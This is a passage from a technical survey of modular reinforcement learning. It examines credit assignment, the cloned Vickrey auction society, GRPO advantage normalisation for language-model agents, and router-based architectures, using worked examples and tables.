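After three episodes, the values of A, B and C are about 0.71, 0.45 and 0.13. Monte Carlo learning with the same step size would have lowered them to about 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13. The single-step rule therefore delays the drop in A's value. The lower values are correct here, but the delay is useful if the agent can find a better last action while A still has a high value.

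### Verdicts on seven algorithms

An algorithm needs both separate weights and separate corrections to count as modular. Chang and colleagues' analysis gives these results, on the assumption that no two steps lead to the same state:

| Algorithm | Separate weights | Separate corrections | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | Yes | Yes | Modular |
| SARSA with a table | Yes | Yes | Modular |
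| Deep Q-network | No | Yes | Not modular |
| Policy gradient with one network | No | No | Not modular |
| PPO with one network | No | No | Not modular |
| PPO with a network for each action | Yes | No | Independent only at the start |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes | Yes | Modular |

The cloned Vickrey society is an agent whose actions bid against one another in an auction at every step. In 2021, Chang and colleagues knew of no other published single-step method that used neural networks and kept the weights for different actions separate.

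Chang and colleagues' verdict applies to the algorithm as they describe it, which differs from the version in their experiments. In the 2020 paper, they call credit assignment "local in time" because each bidder needs to consider only its immediate payoff. But in both papers they trained the bidders with PPO and listed a GAE setting of 0.95. If the code applied this setting to the auction payoffs, as the description implies, a bidder's correction at one step included its payoffs from later steps, which fails the test by their own result on multi-step methods.

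The damage is probably smaller than in an ordinary PPO agent. Each bidder draws its bid from its own probability distribution, so no softmax ties the actions together. A bidder that loses an auction gets a payoff of zero, so the later payoffs in its sum come only from auctions it won. Those payoffs still depend on the other bidders' bids. Comparing this agent with PPO therefore doesn't test a pure single-step method against a multi-step one.

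### Links that the training code adds

The formulas omit some code that can connect separate networks. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists several such additions in the standard implementation of PPO and reports that PPO needs many of them to reach its published performance. Removing them all to keep the corrections separate may therefore produce a worse agent.

One of them is global gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks all the gradients together. *Action Guidance* (2020), a paper on learning to play real-time strategy games, uses a limit of 0.5 for the policy and value networks. With that limit, if an unexpected failure raises the length of C's gradient from 0.4 to 1.2, clipping shrinks A's gradient from 0.3 to 0.12, so A learns less than half as much from its own experience.

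Clipping can't create or reverse a correction, and in this example it makes A change less. Clipping each network separately would remove the link.

Normalising the advantages has a stranger effect. The code subtracts the average advantage in a batch from each one, then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. If a policy-gradient agent with single-step advantages used the three errors from the first episode of the chain as its batch, the result would be:

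| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalising | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| After normalising | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

The single-step rule had left A and B alone, and normalising makes the agent reinforce both.

With larger batches, the effect depends on how common the failures are. If 1% of the steps in a batch have an advantage of −1 and the rest have 0, normalisation changes the zeros to about +0.1 and the failures to about −10. An agent with separate networks could normalise each network's advantages separately, which would stop C's failures from affecting A, but the corrections to A at different steps would still affect one another.

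*Action Guidance* also divides the rewards by a running measure of how much past returns have varied, so the size of the current correction to A can depend on what happened to C in an earlier batch.

### Group-relative training of language models

The same shared averages are central to current training of language models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to one prompt, and the training program scores each answer against the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents, here meaning language models that work through a task over many turns, for instance by running searches or writing code. For answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the usual formula is

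$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The group average takes the place of a critic. With four answers and a reward of 1 for each correct one, the advantages are:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The correction to an answer can therefore shrink to a third of its size because the model did better on its other attempts, even if the answer's text and reward stay the same.

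Chang and colleagues did not consider GRPO, and no published work seems to have applied their criterion to it. By their reasoning, it fails the requirement for separate weights, because the model shares nearly all of them between tokens, and it also fails the requirement for independent corrections. The corrections for every answer depend on the group's mean and standard deviation, and the corrections for all of an answer's tokens depend on that answer's advantage. Within each position, the softmax also links the scores of all the tokens the model could have chosen.

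These links between answers are part of the method's purpose. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the GRPO gradient as a second-order U-statistic, which is an average over pairs of samples. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log probability of answer $i$, the version without the standard deviation can be written, up to a constant factor, as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

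Each term compares two answers and is zero if they earned the same reward. Separating the corrections for different answers would remove the comparison that the method learns from.

In return, the comparison makes the gradient less noisy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that subtracting the group average is equivalent to subtracting the average of the other answers' rewards, apart from a change in the learning rate. Since those rewards don't depend on the answer in question, subtracting them doesn't change its average correction over many groups. The links therefore change individual updates without pushing them in a consistent direction. This argument doesn't cover dividing by the standard deviation, which also depends on the answer's own reward.

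### Credit for single turns

The more serious problem for long tasks is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. An agent might make a useless search in its third turn, find the right document in its tenth and succeed. GRPO then reinforces both decisions equally. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that each action's signal-to-noise ratio is roughly 100 times lower in a 100-turn task with a single pass-or-fail reward than in single-turn reasoning.

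Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give credit to smaller parts of a task, and they reduce the sharing of feedback by different amounts. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes one approach that rewards individual turns separately. Another method, GiGPO, adds advantages for single steps by comparing steps that start from the same state. A turn with its own reward gets some feedback that other turns do not share, but its correction still depends on other turns if the algorithm adds the rewards of later turns or normalises rewards across a batch.

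GiGPO compares alternatives at the same decision, so the outcome of one attempt affects the corrections to other attempts from that state. It needs states to recur across attempts, whereas the result for single-step temporal-difference methods depends on states not recurring within an episode. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) averages over similar states, so it relies less on exact repeats and lets more steps influence one another.

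*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the ordinary GRPO advantage for every token and gives selected segments extra credit. This can distinguish the decisive turn from the others, but every token still receives the shared part of the correction.

The label "turn-level" doesn't guarantee separate credit either. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO with turn-level normalisation, which copies an attempt's reward to each of its turns before computing the mean and standard deviation. All the tokens in an attempt still receive the same advantage, and that advantage now also depends on the length of the other attempts. Suppose one attempt succeeds with a reward of 1 and another fails with a reward of 0. If both take five turns, their advantages are +1 and −1. If the success takes two turns and the failure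 takes eight, the mean over all ten turns is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages become +2 and −0.5.

Better credit may not be enough, because these agents also share their weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, dispute the common view that uniform credit is the main reason agents keep repeating useless actions. Suppose the model takes a flawed action with probability $q$, and the action raises the risk of failure by $r$. Liu and colleagues calculate its expected advantage, weighted by how often the model takes it, as

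$$-\,r\,q\,(1 - q)$$

This is negative whenever the model sometimes avoids the action, so GRPO should discourage the action on average even though it sometimes appears in successful attempts. The calculation would not hold for a flawed action that appears more often in successes than in failures. Liu and colleagues found that repeated actions were more common in failures, but the model still grew more confident in some of them during training.

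They attribute this to similar inputs. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, each turn's prompt differs only slightly from the one before. They updated a model on one prompt and action, then measured how much this changed the probability of a second action given another prompt. The probability shifted noticeably, especially when the two actions were the same. Because each test used one example and one update, averages over a group can't explain the shift. These tests don't prove that the same effect caused the repetition in full training runs, where many updates interact.

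Their formula also suggests that the spillover is most dangerous when the model strongly prefers a flawed action. With $r = 0.2$, the average push against the action is 0.05 when the model takes it half the time, but only 0.018 when it takes it 90% of the time. A small spillover from successful actions in similar situations could then outweigh the correction. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to classify actions as good or bad, so that it would represent similar-looking actions differently. They report better performance.

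## Training separate decision makers by auction

The cloned Vickrey society gives each action its own network, which bids for the right to act. It was the only neural-network agent that Chang and colleagues classed as modular in 2021. In their experiments, it adapted to small changes in a task several times faster than PPO. These results are the main evidence that independent decision mechanisms help an agent learn. But the society differs from PPO in several ways, and the experiments don't show which of these made it adapt faster.

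### One step of the auction

When Chang and colleagues introduced the society in 2020, they gave each member a fixed action and a network that learns how much to bid for it. Every action has two members, called clones. At each step of an episode:

1. Every member observes the state and submits a bid.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays a price equal to the second-highest bid.
3. The winner performs its action, which may earn a reward and moves the environment to a new state.
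4. The members bid for the new state, and the previous winner receives the highest of these bids, multiplied by the discount factor.

Economists call a sealed auction with this pricing rule a Vickrey auction. The payoff of the winner $i$ at step $t$ is

$$U^i_t = \underbrace{r_t + \gamma \max_k b^k_{t+1}}_{\text{income}} \; - \; \underbrace{\max_{j \neq i} b^j_t}_{\text{price}}$$

and every other member gets a payoff of zero.

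In the solved three-room task with a discount factor of 0.9, both clones of B bid 0.90 in the second room. One of them wins, pays 0.90 and opens the door. C then bids 1.00 for the third room, so the winner receives 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90 and breaks even, as do A and C. Because the second-highest bid comes from the winner's clone, the price equals the winner's bid, and the payoff formula becomes the error that Q-learning uses.

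If door C still opens but the final reward has dropped to 0, C pays 1.00 and receives nothing, so its payoff is −1.00. A and B break even, as they would under any single-step rule. If the door is locked instead, the signal is much weaker. C remains in the third room, where its bid is still the highest, so it buys the room for 1.00 and sells it back to itself for 0.90. It loses only 0.10, or 0.01 with the discount factor of 0.99 that Chang and colleagues used.

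Each bidder draws its bid from a beta distribution, which produces random numbers between 0 and 1. The bidder's network outputs the distribution's two parameters, and PPO trains the network to make bids with good payoffs more likely, rather than moving bids directly towards a target. The randomness lets the agent explore, since an action with a lower average bid sometimes wins.

### Why the winner pays the second-highest bid

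The pricing rule removes any reason to bid more or less than an action is worth. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a bidder who values an item at 10 when the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins the item for 7, a gain of 3. A bid of 5 loses the item, and a bid of 20 wins it for the same 7. If the best rival bid were 12, an honest bidder would lose the auction and gain nothing, while a bid of 20 would win the item at a loss of 2. The bid affects only whether the bidder wins, and an honest bidder wins exactly when the price is below the item's value.

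Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy no matter what the rivals do. Chang and colleagues prove that if each action's value to its bidder equals the action's Q-value under the best policy, honest bidding is the only dominant strategy and makes the whole society follow that policy.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder that offers an item's full value never makes a profit. Bidders therefore offer less than the item is worth to them. If $n$ bidders draw their values evenly from the same range starting at zero, each should bid $(n-1)/n$ of its value, which is half its value with one rival and 90% with nine. The right bid for an action would then depend on how many other actions there are.

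The proof of dominance assumes that bidders know their values. But in a task with several steps, the value of winning depends on what others will bid next. Suppose that nobody in the third room bids more than 0.50. B then receives only 0.45 for opening the second door, and if both clones of B still bid the correct Q-value of 0.90, the winner loses 0.45. Because the best bid now depends on what the others do, bidding the Q-value is only part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs.

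For tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps, Chang and colleagues prove the stronger result that honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The proof works backwards from the last step, where income is just the reward, so honest bidding is dominant. Once the last bids are honest, the values at the step before are fixed, and honest bidding is dominant there too.

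The proof doesn't show that learning bidders will reach this equilibrium. Each bidder's value keeps changing while the others learn, and Chang and colleagues call the learning dynamics of such societies an open problem. The correct bid for B still depends on the bid for C, as in other single-step methods.

### Why every action has two bidders

Without clones, a winner can pay less than the previous winner receives. In the second room, B bids 0.90 and the next-best bid is 0.81, so B pays 0.81 while A's income is calculated from 0.90. If B raised its bid to 5, it would still pay 0.81, but A's income would rise to 4.50. A would then learn to bid up to 4.50 for a room worth 0.81. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. A bubble in a useless state is worse, because it rewards the bidders that lead the agent there.

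The worse action can also win indefinitely. Suppose one decision maker's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0, and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing only its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the agent always takes the worse action.

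When bids are honest, clones make the two highest bids equal, which removes the gap between the two payments. Chang and colleagues argue that the extra competition also makes bad equilibria less likely, but these equilibria remain possible when clones learn separately. For example, if one copy of the first action bids 100 and the other three bidders bid 0, no bidder can gain by changing its bid.

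Chang and colleagues' design rules out this equilibrium because both clones of an action use the same weights. If one bids about 100, so does the other, so the price rises to about 100 and the winner loses about 99. Chang and colleagues also tried clones with separate weights and found little difference in overall performance. Random bids may be enough in practice to prevent an extreme bid from lasting, although the theory doesn't guarantee it.

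The two clones can share weights without violating the definition of modularity, because they bid for the same action and bidders for different actions still have separate weights.

### Bucket brigades and the Hayek system

Passing payments backwards through a chain of decisions is a much older idea. In John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade, the winner of a first-price auction paid its bid directly to the previous winner. Jürgen Schmidhuber adapted the scheme to neural networks in 1989 by turning the payments into weight changes. In 1996, Eric Baum observed that the best bid for an action is its Q-value, and he built a system, Hayek, that added new bidders and removed bankrupt ones. According to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that the bidding rules in these systems lead the whole society of bidders to the best policy. An earlier convergence proof for temporal-difference learning covered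 a similar way of passing credit but not the competition between bidders.

### The first experiments

Because the bids are random, two clones rarely bid exactly the same amount, and a programmer has to decide which of the two highest bids to use for each payment. Chang and colleagues compared three versions in 2020:

| Version | The winner pays | The previous winner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid |
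| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid |

They began with a one-step task whose four actions always give rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the correct bids are known. A bidder that always loses learns nothing about its action's value, so they randomly excluded some bidders from each auction to give every bidder a chance to win. The cloned society bid closest to the four true values and chose the best action most reliably. Without clones, the bids were more spread out. First-price bidding and rewards with no price attached also did worse. These results are averages over three runs.

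The next task, Chain, has six states in a row and a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. The society starts at the left and has 20 steps to get there. This tests whether payments can carry the value of the reward back to the start. Without clones, the credit-conserving and bucket-brigade versions learned to bid almost nothing. In the credit-conserving version, a seller received only the second-highest bid, so income shrank with each state further from the goal. In the bucket brigade, the winner paid its own bid, so it kept that bid as low as possible.

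The plain Vickrey version learned bids close to the Q-values, but it developed a bubble even with clones, and the bidder for moving left outbid the one for moving right. The cloned credit-conserving version learned fastest, and its bids were closer to the Q-values than the cloned bucket brigade's. None of the societies without clones found the best policy in the five runs.

Chang and colleagues designed a third task, Duality, to show how the credit-conserving version can fail without clones. It has three states in a row, and the leftmost gives endless penalties. Moving between the middle and rightmost states earns 0.5 in either direction, while staying in the rightmost state earns 0.3. The best policy is to alternate between the middle and rightmost states, earning 0.5 per step.

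In the middle state, the bidder for moving left bids 0 because winning would lead to the penalties. This makes the second-highest bid 0, so the bidder that brings the agent to the middle gets no payment. In the rightmost state, moving left is therefore worth only its reward of 0.5 to its bidder. Staying put earns 0.3 and lets the bidder sell the same state again for the second-highest bid of 0.5, for a total of 0.8 if we ignore discounting. Staying wins every time, and the agent earns 0.3 per step forever. This happens even though all the bids are honest, because the payments give the actions the wrong values. Adding a clone of the bidder for moving right fixes this by raising the second-highest bid in the middle state, and the cloned society learned a better policy.

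In Two Rooms, the small grid world behind the weight measurements described earlier, the agent chose among three ready-made sub-policies instead of single actions. One opened a red door, one went to a green goal and one went to a blue goal. The society learned the first task, reaching the green goal, faster than a PPO agent that used one network to choose among the same sub-policies. When the reward moved to the blue goal, the society adapted much faster, and fewer of its weights changed. A PPO agent that chose individual movements never solved the first task.

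The sub-policies were fixed during this comparison, so it tests only the functions that choose between them. The society had both separate networks and local payments, and either might explain its faster transfer. It also learned the first task faster, so some of its advantage on the second could come from learning faster in general.

In a final test, the society chose two of six rotations and shifts to straighten a distorted image of a digit so that a trained classifier could recognise it. Its average reward was 0.933 out of a possible 1. This result shows that the method can handle images and many starting states (60,000 digits, each distorted in one of eight ways), but not that it does so better than a single network would.

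### Nine changes to a solved task

Chang and colleagues tested in 2021 whether the society adapts faster when only one decision has to change. They used the rooms, doors and keys described earlier and trained agents on tasks of three shapes:

- **Linear chain.** The agent opens A, then B, then C.
- **Common ancestor.** The agent opens A, then B or C depending on which key it finds.
- **Common descendant.** Two different first doors lead to the same last door.

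Each shape had three new tasks, each of which changed one correct decision. In the linear chain, for example, one task replaced A with F, another replaced B with E, and the third replaced C with D.

The paper compares the society with an ordinary PPO agent and a factored PPO agent, which computed each action's raw score in a separate network. Each learner trained on the original task for ten million steps, about twice as many as it took for the learning curves of all the runs to level off, and then continued on a new task. The experiment used ten runs with different random starting weights. An agent counted as having learned the new task once its return stayed within 0.01 of the best possible for 30 rounds of 4,096 steps. The paper gives the best return as 0.8 in this rule but the reward for a solved task as 1, without explaining the difference.

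All three learners learned the original tasks about equally fast. On all nine new tasks, the society needed the least experience, and its results varied less between runs. In the linear chain, its lead was larger when the changed decision came later in the sequence. When only the last door changed, the society learned 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO and 6.1 times as efficiently as factored PPO.

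This pattern fits the idea that errors spread backwards. If the first door changes, the agent stays in the first room until it finds the new door, so it collects no experience in the later rooms that could disturb its choices there. If the last door changes, the agent passes through the first two rooms and then fails in every episode. Chang and colleagues plotted the bids during one such change. In the first two rooms, factored PPO moved away from the correct doors and later returned, while the society's bids changed more independently.

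The forgetting experiment described earlier compared the same three learners on two tasks, one solved by A then C and the other by B then D. Both solutions passed through the same middle room, but one bit of the state showed which task the agent was in.

When training returned to the first task, the society was more than ten times as efficient as PPO, but factored PPO did about as well as the society. Separate networks, even without separate corrections, therefore seem to have been enough to protect old behaviour in this experiment, but not to speed up new learning.

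### What else could explain the advantage

In the most favourable case, factored PPO, which has separate networks, was about 2.3 times as efficient as PPO (13.9 divided by 6.1). Chang and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of 6.1 to the society's independent corrections, because the society and factored PPO both have separate networks. But the two also differ in what they learn. Factored PPO learns probabilities that must add up to one, while the society learns bids that approximate values.

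To separate these explanations, one would need learners that Chang and colleagues didn't run:

| Learner | What it learns | Networks | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Probabilities | One | Yes |
| Factored PPO | Probabilities | One per action | Yes |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Values, through an auction | One per action | Yes |
| Single-step value learning | Values | One | No |
| Single-step value learning | Values | One per action | No |
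| Value learning from whole-episode returns | Values | One per action | No |

If a value learner with one network adapted as fast as the society, separate weights would not explain the society's lead. If separate networks trained on whole-episode returns adapted as fast, separate corrections would not explain it either. The theory classes both the society and single-step learning with separate networks as modular, so a large difference between them would mean that the auction matters in some way the theory leaves out.

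Chang and colleagues left out Q-learning because it can learn from actions its policy would not choose, and they considered such methods too poorly understood for a clean comparison. That reason doesn't apply to SARSA, which learns from the actions its policy takes. They also describe giving each action's Q-value its own network as "straightforward", so experiments with these methods would not have needed a new kind of agent.

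The softmax could account for part of the difference without any link between steps. If an agent opens C with probability 0.99 and the result is worse than expected by 1, the gradient lowers C's raw score by only 0.01 times the step size, compared with 0.5 times the step size at a probability of 0.5. An agent that almost always makes the same choice is therefore slow to change it. The society has no softmax, and Chang and colleagues give this as a reason why its bids could change "more independently and rapidly". All the learners received a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which would have reduced the problem but perhaps not removed it.

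An agent's initial certainty on a new task also depended on whether its network had learned to rely on the room number or the key. In the linear chain, a network that relied on the room number would still favour C when the third room held the key to D. A network that relied on the key would not strongly favour any option, since that key had not appeared in its training. The three kinds of agent may have relied on these two cues to different degrees, which would affect how quickly they learned the new task regardless of how their corrections were computed.

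The methods also differed in network size. PPO's policy network, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, has 766 parameters. Factored PPO's six networks have 3,966 in total, and the society's have slightly more if they again output two parameters per bid. Size can hardly explain the society's lead over factored PPO, but it might partly explain the lead over ordinary PPO.

The bidders also trained with PPO, and their corrections included later payoffs, so they were apparently not the pure single-step learners of the theory either. This also weakens the auction's guarantee, because honest bidding is a dominant strategy only for a bidder that counts only its profit from the current sale. A bidder that counts later profits too might overbid in one room to reach another where it expects to make money.

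The advantage is about half as large in computing time. Ten million steps took six hours for the society and three hours for either PPO agent. If the same ratio held on the new tasks, the society was about seven times as fast as PPO in the best case and three times as fast as factored PPO. Running the bidders in parallel might recover some of the lost advantage. The number of steps matters more than computing time in tasks where experience is hard to collect, such as training a physical robot.

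The tasks were also very small, with two or three decisions per solution, and every change affected exactly one decision. Chang and colleagues kept the tasks minimal to avoid confounding factors and limited their conclusions to this setup. In a longer task, the single-step rule would need more updates to carry the value of a new reward back to the first decision, which could reduce or reverse the society's advantage.

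### Replications and later auctions

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the transfer experiments. In the 2023 dissertation, Chang reprints both papers as chapters and calls for tests with other learning algorithms, transfer problems and domains. In the closing chapter, Chang concludes less cautiously that training on auction payoffs lets the choice functions be "independently updated for more efficient transfer". The experiments show faster transfer on small tasks, but they don't establish that independent updating causes it.

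Later work has mostly extended the market idea in other directions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) notes that in all existing systems of this kind, bidders buy and sell the entire state of the world. A warehouse robot's bidder would have to buy the position of every box and the battery's charge just to move one box. The paper proposes splitting the state into separate goods, as in a real market. This would add a form of modularity that the society lacks, but a simple auction would not be enough, because the value of one good can depend on which others a bidder already has.

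Two studies from 2026 apply auctions to language models. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) reused the bucket brigade and Baum's system of bankruptcies. All their agents use the same frozen language model and differ only in their prompts. Each winning agent pays its bid to the previous winner, and new agents with revised prompts replace those that run out of money. Each agent's bid is fixed from the start, and a new agent's is set slightly above its rivals' so that it wins the first auction it can enter and is tried at least once.

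A population of agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% on a set of mathematics problems in its best run. The average over runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% reported for the same model working alone without those limits. The study doesn't measure whether one agent can change without affecting the rest, but the agents can't interfere with each other through weights because the weights never change. The agents would still not meet the definition of static modularity, because every agent's full description includes the same model.

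Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object to the clones. At the honest equilibrium, a winner with an exact clone always breaks even, so a company that owned one of the agents would have no reason to enter the market and would want to prevent copies. This is a serious problem for a market of separately owned agents, but not for the parts of a single program, which cannot decline to take part.

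Removing competition also failed in their experiments. An agent that was the only possible buyer at some step bid as little as it could, and the agents before it then earned too little to cover their costs. Between these extremes, agents with different costs and abilities could make a profit while the group still solved its tasks. Gemp and colleagues studied profits and success rates, not independence. Their PPO bidders learn from the profit on the current sale, minus a running average of their own past profits. Unlike the bidders of Chang and colleagues, they don't add up payoffs from several steps, so repeating the 2021 transfer tasks with bidders of this kind would come closer to testing the theory.

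## Architectures and training methods that separate sub-policies

The auction society separates the functions that score single actions. Most other modular designs divide an agent into larger parts, such as sub-policies. Many also add a router, which decides which sub-policy acts or how much each one contributes and, unlike the fixed selection rule of the earlier sections, is trained. Nearly all of these designs give the sub-policies separate weights, but far fewer give them separate corrections. If a router learns alongside its sub-policies, a change in one sub-policy can affect the others through the router.

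### Competition for the input

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) divided a recurrent network's hidden state, the memory it carries from one time step to the next, into modules with their own weights. In an ordinary recurrent network, every unit of the state can influence every unit at the next step, so a network with 600 units has 360,000 connections. If the network had to track six unrelated processes, training would have to push 300,000 of these connections to zero, whereas six separate blocks of 100 units start with only the 60,000 useful ones.

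At each time step:

1. Each module divides its attention between the elements of the current input and a blank element.
2. The modules that give the blank the least attention become active. The programmer fixes their number in advance.
3. The active modules update their states with their own weights, and the others keep their states unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules.

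Goyal and colleagues wanted modules that can adapt without requiring others to adapt, which is close to the aim of dynamic modularity. But all the modules share the weights that prepare the input for attention, and a single loss trains the whole network. An inactive module can still learn, because gradients flow through its unchanged state to earlier steps when it was active. The modules are parts of a memory and don't choose actions, so an agent that used them would need a policy that reads their states.

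Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, made whole sub-policies compete. Each sub-policy, or primitive, has an encoder that turns the state $s$ into a random code $z_k$ and a decoder that turns the code into action probabilities. The encoder has an information cost,

$$L_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z_k \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

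The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard bell curve. The penalty is zero if the encoder draws the code from that curve in every state, but the code then gives no information about the state. If the code for some state has a mean of $\mu$ and the same width as the standard curve, the penalty for that state is $\mu^2/2$.

A softmax over the costs decides which primitive acts. Suppose two primitives have codes with means of 2 and 0, so their costs are 2 and 0. Their weights are then about 0.88 and 0.12. The agent can pick the primitive with the higher weight, choose one at random with these probabilities, or blend their actions. The rewards are divided in the same proportions, and each primitive's objective is

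$$J_k = \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k r] - \beta_1 L_k - \beta_2 \sum_j \alpha_j L_j$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the primitive's weight, $r$ is the reward, and the two $\beta$ settings control the strength of the penalties. The last term discourages a single primitive from dominating.

The rule selects the primitive that encodes the most information, even if another would be better to act. A primitive could therefore win by encoding irrelevant details. Only the penalties discourage this, and they apply to the information each primitive encodes, whether or not it is selected.

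Each primitive has its own encoder and decoder, but the weights and the last penalty couple them. If the second primitive's cost rises from 0 to 1, the first one's share of the reward falls from 0.88 to 0.73, although its own encoding hasn't changed. Adding a third primitive with a cost of 2 to the original pair would cut the first one's share from 0.88 to 0.47. Primitives can be added to a trained agent, as Goyal and colleagues did, but they change how often the old ones act and what the old ones learn from.

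In the largest test of transfer, a simulated four-legged "ant" first learned to walk in an open space and then had to reach randomly chosen goals in a maze. The success rates, averaged over five runs, were:

| Method | 3 possible goals | 10 possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| One policy trained with PPO | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic, which learns skills and when to stop them | 18% | 7% |
| Explicit high-level policy over the primitives | 21% | 11% |
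| Meta-learned shared hierarchy | 32% | 5% |
| Competing primitives | 68% | 40% |

The competing primitives began the maze task as four copies of the same walking policy, so they were far from static modularity at the start. All four then kept learning together. The result is good evidence that an agent can work without a central router, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test whether one primitive could change while the others stayed the same.

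### How a router passes dependence between experts

In a mixture of experts, a design from the early 1990s, a router gives each expert a weight, and the output is the weighted sum of what the experts propose. Let expert $j$ propose $a_j$, and let $g_j$ be its weight, which comes from a softmax over the router's raw scores $h_j$. If $\ell$ is the loss, gradient descent pushes the expert's proposal and the router's score in these directions:

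$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j} = -g_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}, \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = -g_j\,(a_j - a)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}, \qquad a = \sum_j g_j a_j$$

Both expressions contain the combined output $a$, which depends on every expert. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.5, the right output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The first expert proposes 0.8 in both of these cases:

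| | Second expert proposes 0.2 | Second expert proposes 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined output | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correction to the first expert | +0.25 | 0 |
| Correction to the first expert's router score | +0.075 | 0 |

When the second expert outputs 1.2, the two experts' errors cancel and neither expert learns anything. The first expert is now tuned to the second's error, so replacing the second with a perfect expert would make the output worse.

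When the second expert outputs 0.2, the router moves weight towards the first. The first expert then gets a larger share of future corrections, so the second learns more slowly even though it has more to learn. This can continue until the router gives one expert nearly all the weight.

If the router chooses one sub-policy at a time, their outputs are no longer blended, but the softmax still makes each one's chance of being chosen depend on the others' scores. Suppose a warehouse robot's gripping sub-policy starts to fail. The router lowers the gripping sub-policy's score, and the softmax raises the chance that the reaching sub-policy takes over when there is a box to grip. The reaching sub-policy then trains on gripping, which may make it worse at reaching.

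### Language-gated policies

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (Arora, 2025) presents LEXPOL, a mixture of policies for multi-task agents. A pretrained language model encodes a short description of the task, and a small network, the router, turns the encoding into weights for several policies. All the policies receive the same state, and the agent's action is the weighted sum of theirs. The policies have separate parameters, but one policy loss updates all of them together with the router.

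Arora tested LEXPOL on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and closing doors. All the agents in the comparison used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy alongside value estimates. After two million steps per task, the average success rates over ten runs were:

| Agent | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 45% | 30% |
| Mixture of experts | 78% | 53% |
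| CARE, which routes between state encoders | 82% | 56% |
| LEXPOL | 86% | 64% |
| A separate agent for each task | 93% | 72% |

In the earlier mixture-of-experts design, all experts receive features from one shared network, so even their weights are only partly separate. LEXPOL performed better than the mixture of experts and CARE, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Separate agents did best and are also the most independent, since tasks share neither weights nor corrections. But they can't apply what they learned on one task to another. Interference could explain the single policy's low scores, although Arora points to another cause: the same input number can describe a door in one task and a window in the next.

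Adding CARE's state encoders to LEXPOL, with separate routers for the encoders and the sub-policies, raised the success rate on ten tasks to 90%. But after only 100,000 steps per task, the combination reached 30%, while LEXPOL alone reached 39%. Arora attributes the combination's lower early success rate to the difficulty of training more networks.

### An insect-inspired controller

Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, divides a controller into modules modelled on an insect's brain. Separate encoders process different kinds of sensory input, and another layer fuses their outputs. One module tracks the agent's heading, another stores associations, and a recurrent "command center" combines everything. Four local controllers then propose movements to stabilise, avoid, approach or explore. Each also outputs a priority, and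 a softmax over the priorities sets each proposal's weight.

Only the last stage resembles a set of sub-policies. The four controllers have separate weights, but they all depend on the same command signals, which depend on the same fused sensory input. PPO trains the whole system with a single total loss, so a failure to avoid an obstacle can change the shared layers and, through them, the approach controller's behavior.

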